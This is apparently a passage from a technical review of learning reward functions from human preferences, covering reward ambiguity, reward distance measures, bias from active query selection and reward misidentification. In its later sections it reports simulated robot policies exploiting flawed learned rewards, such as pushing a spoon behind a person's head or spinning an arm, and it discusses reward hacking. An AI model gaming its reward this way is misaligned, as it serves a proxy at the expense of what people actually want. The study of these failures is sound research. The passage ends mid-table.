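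### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity as harmless for a particular use if every reward that fits the data gives the same result. Ambiguity about the dish robot's missing weight is harmless in the old kitchen, where no choice affects gentleness, but not in the new one. Ambiguity from potential shaping is harmless whenever the reward is used to find the best policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) concludes that if the person can see everything that happens, comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise completely determine the best policy in a fixed environment, even though they do not determine the reward.

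Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter standard. They call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment with the same states. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states are equivalent to (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), because subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. No data can distinguish equivalent rewards, but there is no need to distinguish them. When two rewards agree in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another, observing behaviour in more environments can tell them apart. Amin and Singh study demonstrations, but a few comparisons with the adjustable gripper would solve the dish robot's problem in the same way.

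Good behaviour in the source is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in the target. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a program that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The program correctly goes to A when it can, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the state the person likes least.

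A change in the dynamics can have the same effect without removing any state. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a small grid. Both lead to the same route when every move succeeds. When the ground is slippery, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour that loses 1 point to avoid the risk of a fall that loses 4. Someone who watched the robot only on dry ground could not tell which reward it had learned.

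Suppose sliding a glass along the counter leaves it upright half the time and knocks it over half the time. One reward gives 10 for an upright glass and −6 for a fallen one, and another swaps these values. Sliding is worth 2 on average under both, so an expert would behave the same way whichever one they maximised. On a non-slip counter, where 90% of glasses stay upright, sliding is worth 8.4 under the sensible reward and −4.4 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistributing reward between outcomes in this way can give an action any value wherever the dynamics have changed, so a reward learned from demonstrations alone comes with no guarantee in the new setting. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion for a change in the discount rate, but find that a change of starting state is harmless if every state was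 reachable to begin with.

Comparisons of trajectories are better in this respect, because the person sees what happened to the glass. One question comparing an upright glass with a fallen one would expose the perverse reward. But if glasses never fall in the source, comparing trajectories from it also leaves the value of a fall undetermined.

The result also assumes that the reward for a step can vary freely with its outcome. Skalse and colleagues note that the reshuffling disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action, and that linear rewards may also reduce the ambiguity. A robot with a weight on "glass upright" can apply it to any counter. This is a large part of why hand-picked features help rewards transfer. But the benefit comes from the designer's assumption that the same features and weights still apply, which the answers do not test.

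### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Researchers who know the true reward, as they do in simulation, can measure how far a learned reward is from it. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because doubling a reward changes every number but no behaviour. Gleave and colleagues' measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, avoids this in two steps. The first removes potential shaping by adjusting the reward for each step from state s to state s′ by action a:

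adjusted R(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. Raising the potential of any state changes the original reward and the averages by opposite amounts, which cancel. The second step calculates the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of steps, called the coverage distribution:

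EPIC distance = √((1 − correlation) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that it does not change with scale, constant shifts or shaping, none of which affects the best policy. Path and Cliff are 0.27 apart, although they produce the same behaviour on dry ground.

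In the dish robot example, the distance depends heavily on the coverage distribution. Each of the robot's options is a single choice, so only the correlation step is needed. If the three features vary independently and by equal amounts, the weights (2, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 0) have a correlation of 0.60 and a distance of 0.45. If gentleness varies a tenth as much as the other features, the distance falls to 0.07. If gentleness does not vary, the distance is zero, so a researcher who used only paths from the old kitchen would conclude that the robot had learned the owner's preferences perfectly.

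Gleave and colleagues tested this dependence in a simulated maze, where a moving point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They measured distances using steps from random movement, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two. They also trained policies on each reward, in the original maze and in one where the wall had moved. They designed one of the rewards, Mirage, to mislead policies. It matches the true reward except near a spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Returns in the table are averages over nine training runs, and values closer to zero are better.

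| Reward | Distance (random steps) | Distance (expert steps) | Distance (mixture) | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from simulated comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

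The reward learned from comparisons transferred well to the maze with the moved wall. The Mirage reward produced the worst policies in the table, yet it looked nearly perfect on random steps and on expert steps because neither often came near the trap. Its flaw showed only on the mixture, so Gleave and colleagues recommend covering every step that might plausibly occur. They prove that a small EPIC distance limits the loss from acting on the learned reward, even under new dynamics, but only if the coverage distribution includes the steps that the resulting policies would take.

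Later researchers disagree about whether to count steps that are impossible in the current environment. EPIC includes them because they may be possible elsewhere. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward is inaccurate on steps unlike its training data, and proposes a distance that takes the dynamics into account. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also build the dynamics into their distances, which are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one of these distances had a correlation of 0.86 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. However, using them requires specifying the environment, and for transfer the relevant one is the target, whose dynamics may be unknown.

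With a real person, there is no true reward to compare the learned one against. Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest cluster, since several methods led to it. Similar results from several methods are reasonable evidence against a flaw in one method, but not evidence that the questions covered everything that matters. Several methods trained on answers from the old kitchen could all give gentleness a weight of zero.

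## How choosing the questions can bias the estimate

The dish robot misjudged its owner because none of its answers contained information about gentleness. A program can also be wrong about a feature it has asked about many times, and active selection could make that error hard to escape. The argument for this kind of lock-in is a loop:

1. The program uses its current estimate to choose the next query.
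2. The answers therefore form an unrepresentative sample, unlike the situations in which the robot will use the reward.
3. The program fits its reward function to that sample as if it were typical.
4. The new estimate chooses the next query, so a mistaken estimate can lead to queries that never correct it.

Active selection always uses the current estimate to choose questions, and it deliberately collects an unrepresentative sample. Further answers can correct an error in the estimate only if the reward function can express what the person wants and the prior allows for it. The selection process does not check either condition.

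### When the model is right

A pollster who interviewed only undecided voters would misjudge an election, and chosen queries look like the same mistake. But Bayes' rule does not treat the answers as a cross-section of the person's opinions. It compares how probable each answer was, given the query, under each candidate w. Including the choice of queries in the formula shows why that choice does no harm:

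P(w | queries, answers) ∝ P(w) × product over queries of [P(answer | query, w) × P(query | earlier queries and answers)]

The program chooses each query without access to the true w, so the last factor is the same for every candidate and cancels when the program rescales the probabilities. The posterior is therefore the same as if the queries had been fixed in advance. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) report in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that MacKay dismissed the worry about selection on similar grounds in 1992. They point out that this argument assumes a well-specified model, meaning one whose candidates include the truth.

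Simulations match the theory when that assumption holds. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, fitted curves to noisy points from a quadratic. With a quadratic model, chosen points reduced the prediction error faster than random ones, and both methods ended at the lowest error the model could reach. The results were the same with a cubic model, because a cubic with one coefficient set to zero is a quadratic.

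The prior can also bias the estimate. If it gives the true weights a probability of zero, no answer can raise that probability, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. A prior that is overconfident, but doesn't rule out the true weights, can keep the program from asking informative questions. Suppose two paths differ in one feature, and the reward gap between them is 2.5 in one direction or the other, depending on whether the person likes that feature. Asking the person to compare them yields an expected 0.61 bits. If the prior concentrates on weights a tenth as large, the predicted gap is 0.25 and the expected information falls to 0.011 bits. The program will then ask almost any other question first. It should ask this one eventually, but a person who answers only ten questions may never see it.

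### A preference for moderate speed

Now suppose the model cannot represent the person's preference. Someone wants a robot to go faster up to a speed of 5, but above 5 they prefer slower speeds. Their reward equals the speed up to 5 and, above 5, equals 10 minus the speed. The program models the reward as w × speed, with three equally likely candidates: w = 1 (faster is better), w = 0 (speed does not matter) and w = −1 (slower is better).

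If the only stored paths are slow ones, the program might ask ten times about speeds of 1 and 4. The person picks 4 with 95% probability each time, so they will probably pick it all ten times. If the speeds are instead drawn at random from 0 to 10, the person prefers the faster option in only half of the pairs, because they prefer it exactly when the two speeds add up to less than 10. The right-hand column of the table represents this mixture with five queries about 1 and 4 and five about 6 and 9.

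| | Slow speeds only | Whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Faster, ten times | Faster five times, slower five times |
| Probability of w = 1 | 99.8% | 0.02% |
| Probability of w = 0 | 0.2% | 99.96% |
| Probability of w = −1 | Almost 0 | 0.02% |
| Speed the robot picks | 10 | Any, since all speeds tie |
| Person's reward | 0 | 2.5 on average |

The slow queries lead to high confidence in a linear rule that is wrong at every speed above 5. The robot therefore moves at 10, which the person likes no better than standing still. The error can't be detected from the ten answers, because the linear rule and the true one make the same predictions below 5.

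The random queries expose the model's misfit, though they do not fix it. The remaining candidate, w = 0, gives each option a 50% chance on every question, yet the person chose 4 over 1 every time and 6 over 9 every time. Under w = 0, that pattern has a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring, so anyone who compared the predictions with the answers would see that something was wrong.

The narrow range of stored paths caused the error here, and random queries about the same slow paths would have been just as misleading. Active selection can cause a different error even when the whole range is available. For these three candidates, the most informative pair is always 0 against 10, because w = 1 and w = −1 predict opposite answers with near certainty. But this person finds the two speeds equally bad and picks at random. After a few mixed answers, the program is almost sure that speed does not matter,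 and this time the answers do look like coin flips. Using the linear model to select the question has therefore hidden the model's flaw. The mini-golf robot with a linear reward had a similar problem, since its queries covered only the edges of the range.

### Simulated gamblers

Sloman and colleagues tested the same combination of a wrong model and chosen queries on preferences. They simulated people deciding whether to accept or decline gambles from a set of 200, each with some chance of winning one amount and otherwise losing another. They modelled people as following expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. When the simulated people did follow it, chosen queries led to the best possible predictions sooner than random ones.

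The researchers then simulated people who follow cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better than expected utility theory does, partly by letting losses count for more than equal gains. They set the parameters so that no version of expected utility theory could reproduce these people's choices. Averaged across 1,000 simulations, the chosen queries led to worse predictions than random ones over the course of 100 queries. The gap was generally larger when the model fitted the person less well.

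The random queries had an advantage in this test because they came from the same 200 gambles used to score the predictions. Fitting a wrong model to a random sample moves the model towards the best compromise for the situations sampled. If the robot later works somewhere else, the best compromise may be different, and random queries from the old setting lose this advantage.

The curve-fitting experiments also show that choosing queries can cause bias even when the answers don't affect later queries. In linear regression with a fixed noise level, the most informative next point depends on which points the program has already measured, but not on the values it found there, so the program could list all its queries before seeing any answers. When Sloman and colleagues fitted a straight line to a quadratic, chosen points still gave worse predictions than random ones, because the sample was unrepresentative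 and the model was wrong.

One remedy is to assume that the data are noisier than they really are. Assuming ten times as much noise removed the penalty for choosing points in the regression experiments. The assumed noise affects both the choice of points and the fit, so the researchers repeated the test using the points chosen under the original assumption. The improvement was almost the same, so it came mainly from drawing weaker conclusions from each answer, not from choosing better questions. Assuming more noise also reduced the bias in the gambling experiment. The drawback is that it takes more answers to reach the same certainty.

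### An overlooked group

However, feedback can itself harm the estimate. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives an example in which a program has to label points on a line as plus or minus. It must use a single cut-off, with minus on the left and plus on the right. The points fall into four groups.

| Group, from left to right | Share of points | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | Minus |
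| B | 5% | Plus |
| C | 5% | Minus in the left half, plus in the right half |
| D | 45% | Plus |

The best cut-off lies between A and B, and mislabels only the left half of C, for an error of 2.5%. The program begins with a few random points, then repeatedly places the cut-off where it best fits the labels so far and queries the nearest unlabelled point. The random points probably come from A and D, since together they hold 90% of the data. Ten random points have a 60% chance of including none from B. In that case, the first cut-off falls in C, and so does every later query. The cut-off ends up in the middle of C and mislabels all of B, for an error of 5%. More labels don't correct this, because none of them come from B.

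Dasgupta describes an algorithm that avoids this problem. It keeps every cut-off whose error is within a margin of the lowest error, and requests a label for any point on which these cut-offs disagree. At first they include every cut-off between A and D, so the program does not overlook B. The margin is essential because a program that treated every label as correct would discard the best cut-off after seeing one minus in C, since no cut-off can put a plus to the left of a minus. A Bayesian program that averages over many candidates could make the same mistake if it assumed too little noise.

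Despite this caution, the algorithm keeps much of the reduction in labels. When even the best rule makes some errors and the goal is high accuracy, the number of labels needed is multiplied by roughly the best rule's error rate. An error rate of 2.5% would cut the labels to about a fortieth, ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on the data. A program can therefore still choose questions efficiently when its model is wrong, as long as it does not discard alternatives too early.

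### Correcting for an unrepresentative sample

If the problem is that some kinds of query are too common in the sample, a natural response is to give them less weight. Farquhar and colleagues derived weights that do this exactly. Their program picks each query at random, but with a higher probability for the informative ones. If the pool contains N items, M of them end up with answers, and the program picked item number m with probability q, its weight is:

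weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

When ten items are chosen from a pool of 100 and answered, the first item has a weight of 1 if its probability of being picked was 0.01, as in uniform random selection. The weight is 0.27 if that probability was five times higher and 4.6 if it was five times lower. For a fixed prediction rule, the weighted average error on the chosen items is an unbiased estimate of the average error over the whole pool, provided every item had some chance of being chosen. Programs that always pick the top-scoring item do not meet this condition, but they can meet it by occasionally picking at random.

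The weights clearly helped when Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to curved data, but not when they trained neural networks. They trained networks of about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, using a collection in which some digits were rarer than others and some labels were wrong. The weights removed the bias from the estimated error and made the estimate less variable, but networks trained with them recognised digits slightly less accurately. With other image sets and training methods, using the weights gave results similar to or slightly worse than training without them.

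This happened because two biases had been cancelling out. A large network fits its training examples too closely, which makes its error look smaller than it is, while active selection favours difficult examples, which makes the error look larger. Removing only the second bias left the first uncorrected. Linear regression can hardly overfit, so selection bias was its main problem. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the weights mainly for simple models, and for measuring a model's accuracy after training. They also warn that the weights matter less when the training data do not represent the setting where the model will be used. For example, weighting ten answers to represent the old kitchen does not make them represent a new one.

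Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, put this cancelling of errors into a general formula. They compare the truth with the best rule that the model can express and with the rule it actually learned:

average squared error = average of (best − truth)² + average of (learned − best)² + 2 × average of (best − truth) × (learned − best)

All the averages are over the situations of use. More data cannot reduce the first term. The last term is negative when the two errors tend to point in opposite directions, so learning the "wrong" rule can partly make up for a limited model. For the person who likes moderate speed, the best straight line for speeds from 0 to 10 is flat at 2.5, but the program learned from the slow queries that the reward equals the speed. At a speed of 5, the flat line is 2.5 too low and the learned rule is 2.5 above it, so the learned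 rule is exactly right. At 10, the flat line is 2.5 too high and the learned rule is 7.5 above it, so the learned rule is 10 too high.

Tang and colleagues used this idea in a new acquisition function. It favours points that are informative, that make the sample more like the situations of use, and where the two errors are likely to offset each other. The program cannot observe this offsetting directly, so it trains a second model to give different predictions from the first and looks for points where the two differ. When the model was wrong, this method predicted better than both random sampling and ordinary information gain in three tests: fitting a curve, locating sources of sound and timing blood samples in a drug trial. In the sound and drug tests, it also collected the least representative samples of all the methods. Whether an unrepresentative sample does harm therefore depends on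 where it departs from the situations of use and how the model is wrong there. None of the three tests involved preferences, and the method requires information about the situations in which the model will be used.

### A reward that can bend

A more direct solution is to use a reward function that can express more preferences. Park and Collins (2026) tested this in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* on simulated users of assistive devices such as exoskeletons. In each round, the program tries a new setting, measures its effects on the user and asks whether the user prefers it to the previous one. The program isn't given the effects a setting will have on this user or which effects the user values, so it learns a forward model, which predicts effects from settings, together with a reward function, which scores the effects.

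The 30 simulated users had curved reward functions over eight effects. With a linear reward model, the program stopped improving while its error on held-out preferences was still above 10%. With a Gaussian process, it kept improving, and its error was about 7% after 1,000 queries. Both versions used chosen queries, so the comparison shows that the linear model increased the error, but not whether choosing the queries made that increase larger. A linear model's accuracy would also have been limited with random queries.

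The Gaussian process assumed smooth rewards of the same kind that Park and Collins had used to generate the users. When they broke this match by generating users in three other ways, including with small neural networks, the error stayed between 6.4% and 7.7%. Leaving out effects that mattered to the user raised the error much more, because a flexible curve cannot make up for a feature that the program does not measure. Including irrelevant effects raised it only a little.

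The study also compared how many queries different selection methods needed to reduce the error to 10%: about 958 for random selection, 563 for information gain, and 413 for Boundary Lookahead, the researchers' own method. Boundary Lookahead estimates how much a trial would reduce uncertainty across 32 settings whose ranking against the current one is still unclear, rather than only for the pair in the query. At two minutes per query, it would save a user about 18 hours of trials compared with random selection.

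Information gain did worse than random selection both on the easiest test pairs, where one option was far better, and with the largest number of effects. Park and Collins suggest that it tended to select questions from poorly explored regions, where the candidate rewards disagreed only because each extrapolated differently. This happened even though the reward model suited the users, so a correct posterior does not guarantee useful questions.

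The difference between the methods also grew when the task changed. After 1,000 queries, Boundary Lookahead and information gain found about equally good settings when all settings were available. The researchers then restricted four of the eight controls to part of their range, as a different device or a safety rule might, and repeated this for 210 combinations without asking any new questions. Boundary Lookahead came closest to the best available setting on average. The preferences learned with information gain had a weakness that did not show in the original task, and Boundary Lookahead largely avoided it. These results all come from simulations in which each user's preferences stayed the same.

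### Repairing the prior

A program can also start with a misleading prior, the problem Merker and colleagues set out to fix. Before the first query, their robot learns from ten demonstrations by a simulated teacher who ignores one or two of the features that matter. The standard approach computes a posterior from these demonstrations and uses it as the prior for the queries. For an ignored feature, that prior can point in the wrong direction, and the robot uses its early queries to correct it.

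The informed prior treats each feature according to how well it was learned from the demonstrations. A method from the group's earlier work uses the variation in the demonstrations to detect neglected features. Irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple on the desk, are identified by asking a language model about each feature ten times and counting its answers as votes.

| Diagnosis of the feature | Informed prior on its weight |
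|---|---|
| Well taught | Keeps the average and spread learned from the demonstrations |
| Neglected | Flat, so the answers alone determine the weight |
| Irrelevant | Centred on zero, and narrower when the vote is clearer |

The program then selects queries by ordinary information gain. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so most of the queries are about them too.

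Merker and colleagues tested this on the coffee mug and on a second scene, in which the arm carries a sharp utensil near a stove and a person. They scored each estimate by the true reward of the 20 paths it ranked highest. The informed prior beat the standard method by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in the case where the teacher had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

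Most of this gain seems to come from removing false information. One alternative kept the misleading prior but chose queries about the neglected features. It learned more slowly than the informed prior, so asking about the right features was not enough while the prior was still wrong about them. Another alternative corrected only the irrelevant features and improved on the standard method by less.

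The diagnosis can also be wrong. When it labelled a well-taught feature as neglected, the informed prior discarded a good estimate, so the robot started from a worse position, though the answers later made up for the loss. The opposite mistake could last longer. If the language model classified an important feature as irrelevant, the prior would hold that feature's weight near zero, and a program choosing questions by information gain would be unlikely to ask about it.

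The twelve people in the mug study each worked under four conditions, with and without the informed prior and with and without an explanation naming the neglected feature. The researchers supplied the correct diagnosis, so the study did not test what happens when the diagnosis is wrong. After ten queries, the informed prior and the explanation had each improved the estimate significantly (p < 0.001 for both). Each helped by about the same amount alone, and using both worked best.

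Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload people reported from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. They did not significantly improve people's sense that the questions covered what mattered, and people did not significantly prefer the conditions with explanations. One participant was not "sure how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors."

That doubt matters because guided answers about a single neglected feature eventually made the estimate worse in the longer simulations, even with the informed prior. With two neglected features, the informed prior did about as well with explanations as without them. When Merker and colleagues added explanations to the standard prior, progress levelled off below what that prior achieved alone, in both scenes and with either one or two neglected features. The guided answers showed how the person felt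 about the neglected feature but not how to balance it against the others, and they did not correct the false weights on irrelevant features.

A test with a real robot arm carrying a knife past a stove and a cat pointed to the same need for balance. When the demonstrations had not accounted for the cat, the standard method still took the knife too close to it after ten queries, while the informed prior kept the knife clear of both the cat and the stove. When the demonstrations had not accounted for the direction of the blade, even random queries led to similar paths, because the stored paths varied widely in direction. Paths that stayed clear of both the cat and the stove were rarer, so the robot had fewer pairs from which to learn to balance the two.

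Merker and colleagues propose widening the person's focus as the answers settle each neglected feature. Early explanations would name only the neglected feature, and later ones would bring back the well-taught features, so that the answers also showed how to trade the features off against each other. They have not tested this, and they note that studies with people would be needed to find out when to widen the focus and whether changing the instructions partway through would make the questions harder to answer.

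## Rewards that pass the test and fail in use

Researchers usually test a learned reward by holding back some of the person's answers and counting how many it predicts. A reward can predict almost all of them and still produce behaviour the person would hate, even if it is a flexible model trained on tens of thousands of answers.

### A spoon behind the head

Suppose a robot arm is feeding someone who only wants the spoon to be close to their mouth. The true reward is then minus the distance between the spoon and the mouth. A program could instead learn a signed distance that is negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it.

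| Position of the spoon | True reward | Signed reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | +20 |

If the spoon stays in front of the face in every trajectory, the two rewards predict the same answers. Testing on held-out answers won't reveal the difference either, because those answers are about the same kind of trajectory. But a policy trained on the signed reward will push the spoon past the mouth and behind the head, where the score is higher.

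Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found this behaviour in a simulated feeding robot. Few, if any, of the trajectories used to train its reward had gone behind the head. They call the general problem reward misidentification, in which a reward predicts held-out comparisons well but leads to poor behaviour when a policy optimises it. The cause here was causal confusion, in which training gives weight to something that merely accompanies what the person cares about. The two are correlated in the data, but optimisation then separates them.

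The problem was similar for the person who liked moderate speeds, but there a linear model could not represent a preference that rises and then falls. The feeding robot's reward was a neural network, which could have represented the turn at the mouth, but the answers did little to make the network learn it.

### Three tasks and 52,326 comparisons

The feeding robot was one of three main tasks in what Tien and colleagues describe as the first systematic study of this problem in preference learning. In the other two, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target with its tip (Reacher), and a robot has to scratch an itch on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and made worse versions of it by replacing some of its actions with random ones. They used the true reward to judge, without error, which trajectory in each pair was better. They then trained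 a reward model on these preferences and used it to train a new policy.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward | Learned reward's score for its own policy | Learned reward's score for the true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 0.10 | 0.83 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 98% | 0.60 | 0.99 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 93% | 0.01 | 0.97 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

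In every task, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one (last two columns), so the bad behaviour can't be explained by reinforcement learning failing to find a better policy.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training data, good states had slightly higher joint speeds than bad ones, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning produces such high speeds that even a small weight can dominate the reward. The reward model had correctly ranked a trajectory with a folded arm below one that reached the target.

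These results come from the largest dataset. The next table gives the success rates for all three sizes.

| Comparisons | Trajectories compared | Reacher | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 40 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 7,140 | 120 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| 52,326 | 324 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Having too few answers is therefore not the only cause of a wrong reward. More answers clearly helped with feeding but barely with the other two tasks. However, the researchers enlarged the datasets by comparing every possible pair, so the number of comparisons grew 67-fold but the number of trajectories only eightfold. Error-free answers to all 52,326 comparisons amount to a ranking of 324 trajectories, which takes only about 2,240 bits to specify, so most of the answers were implied by others. A program that chose its questions well could have learned the same ranking from far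 fewer answers, but it would have found few trajectories, if any, with the spoon behind the head.

The failure is not inevitable. Tien and colleagues also tested a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. When the reward was learned from at least 7,140 comparisons, it scored the policy trained on the true reward about as high as the policy trained on the learned reward, or higher.

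Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, give a mathematical account of why more answers from the same source may not help. They study training that fits a language model's policy directly to comparisons. For one feature that matters and one that merely accompanies it, each scaled so that the average squared difference within a pair is 1, their result for small reward gaps reduces to:

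weight on the accompanying feature ∝ (b₂ − ρ × b₁) / (1 − ρ²)

Here b₁ is how much higher, on average, the chosen options score on the feature that matters, b₂ is the corresponding difference for the accompanying feature, and ρ measures how closely the two features move together. If ρ is 1, the formula breaks down because any split of the weight between the features fits the data. Otherwise, the accompanying feature gets zero weight only if b₂ = ρb₁.

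That condition holds if people's choices depend only on the feature that matters and follow the Bradley-Terry model, and enough answers will then expose the false feature. But if people also slightly favour longer or more formal text, or if the model of choice is wrong, the weight usually settles at some other value. In that case, more answers of the same kind only make the estimate of that wrong value more precise.

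### Distractors, noise and hidden features

Tien and colleagues varied one part of their set-up at a time to find out what made misidentification worse. Removing distractors, which are inputs that do not affect the true reward, greatly improved behaviour in Reacher, and behaviour worsened almost linearly with the number of distractors left in. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the misused input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does affect the true reward.

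Correcting one false feature can also shift the problem to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) found that penalising length made language models' responses shorter but more confident, while accuracy on free-form factual questions fell.

Bradley-Terry mistakes are useful in theory, but they did harm in these experiments. In one test, they flipped fewer than 3% of the answers and test accuracy stayed high, but the policies got much worse. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5% that had learned from less data. On the training data for the feeding task, rewards learned from noisy answers were closer to the true reward by EPIC distance than rewards learned from error-free answers, but they were further from it on the steps that the trained policies took.

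Hiding the food from the feeding robot's reward model cut the success rate from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, because the reward itself taught it not to spill. A reward model may therefore need information that the robot's policy can do without. (The 97% is also well above the 60% in the main feeding experiment, so details of the set-up matter a great deal.)

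For itch scratching, the researchers gave the reward model all the low-level information it needed, including positions, forces and the previous contact point, but it still failed to learn what a scratch was. Adding a single input recording whether the robot had just scratched improved performance dramatically. This is a strong argument for hand-picked features, at least where someone knows which features matter.

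Larger reward models did not reliably solve the problem. With the small dataset, they led to worse behaviour than smaller models did. With the large dataset, performance on the feeding task improved steadily with model size, but performance on Reacher improved at first and then fell below that of the smallest model.

### Asking about the robot's latest behaviour

If optimisation leads the robot to behaviour that the answers did not cover, an obvious remedy is to ask about that behaviour. Tien and colleagues report trying this in an appendix. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the current policy, compared them with all the stored trajectories and with one another, and trained the reward and the policy a little further. The reward's test error remained very low, but the policy still behaved poorly.

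The experiment did not test information-based selection, because the program labelled every new pair instead of scoring possible questions by how informative their answers might be. That would come to 1,245 comparisons in the first round if it started with 120 stored trajectories. The new trajectories came from wherever the policy went, not from where plausible rewards disagreed. The experiment does show that fresh comparisons alone are not enough.

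McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained a reward and a policy together on HalfCheetah, then froze the reward and used it to train a new policy from scratch. With the same number of comparisons, giving the original policy more training between rounds of questions made it perform better but made the new policy perform worse. A well-trained policy produces mostly good behaviour, so the answers may contain little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good. The effect did not appear in the small grid worlds they also tested.

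Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, had more success with questions about the latest policy. They start with a flawed, hand-written reward and learn a correction to it. Each question compares a trajectory from the policy that maximises the current reward with one from a reference policy, such as an older controller. If the answer contradicts the hand-written reward, the program could raise the score of the better trajectory or lower that of the worse one. Their method favours lowering, because most known cases of reward hacking involve behaviour that a reward overrates. On a set of tasks designed to provoke such failures, the method needed substantially fewer simulated answers than learning a reward from scratch, because the hand-written reward already supplied much of the necessary information.

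Tien and colleagues also tried to keep the policy close to the training data with a KL penalty, which they estimated with a second neural network. The policy's behaviour got worse, because it could now exploit errors in the penalty as well as in the reward.

### Whether information gain prevents the confusion

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested active selection on this problem. "Offline" means the program can ask only about trajectories from a fixed collection. They built six small grid worlds with misleading correlations. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. Good trajectories go straight to the goal and stop there, so still water predicts success, even though the water settles wherever the agent stops. In the other three, the goal usually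 has the same position or colour during training, but not in the test.

At most 10% of the trajectories in each collection had low returns, to mimic settings where failure has serious consequences. The limit was 300 queries, or 600 in the two harder worlds. The researchers compared random queries with information gain, volume removal and their own method, IMPEC. The table gives the average true return of the final policies over five runs.

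| World | Random queries | Information gain | Volume removal | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.9 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 18.1 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.2 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 11.8 |
| Lava | 8.7 | 13.3 | 9.8 | 17.7 |
| Lava, goal moves in the test | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Fetch a key | 10.6 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 11.5 |
| Go to a door | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Information gain did no better than random queries overall. Its average was lower in four of the six worlds, and none of its differences from random was statistically significant. Volume removal had a higher average than random in five worlds, but none of its differences was significant either. With five runs and such variable results, a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

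The result is disappointing because active selection is meant to find rare, informative pairs, and the collections did contain exceptions to the false rule. The rewards that the program treats as plausible may all have learned the same false rule. They would then predict the same preferences for the exceptions too, so the program would have no basis for selecting them.

IMPEC combines information gain with sorting. It picks the trajectory whose place in a ranked list would be most informative, then finds that place by comparing it with trajectories already on the list. With 30 trajectories on the list, about five comparisons are enough to place a new one, and the program can then deduce how it compares with all the others. However, one wrong answer can produce many wrong deductions, and the experiments used little noise.

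IMPEC had the highest average in five worlds, but the evidence for it is fairly weak, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.37 against random queries. In a follow-up with 25 runs per version, Chen and colleagues counted how many ended in failure:

| Version | Failed runs out of 25 |
|---|---|
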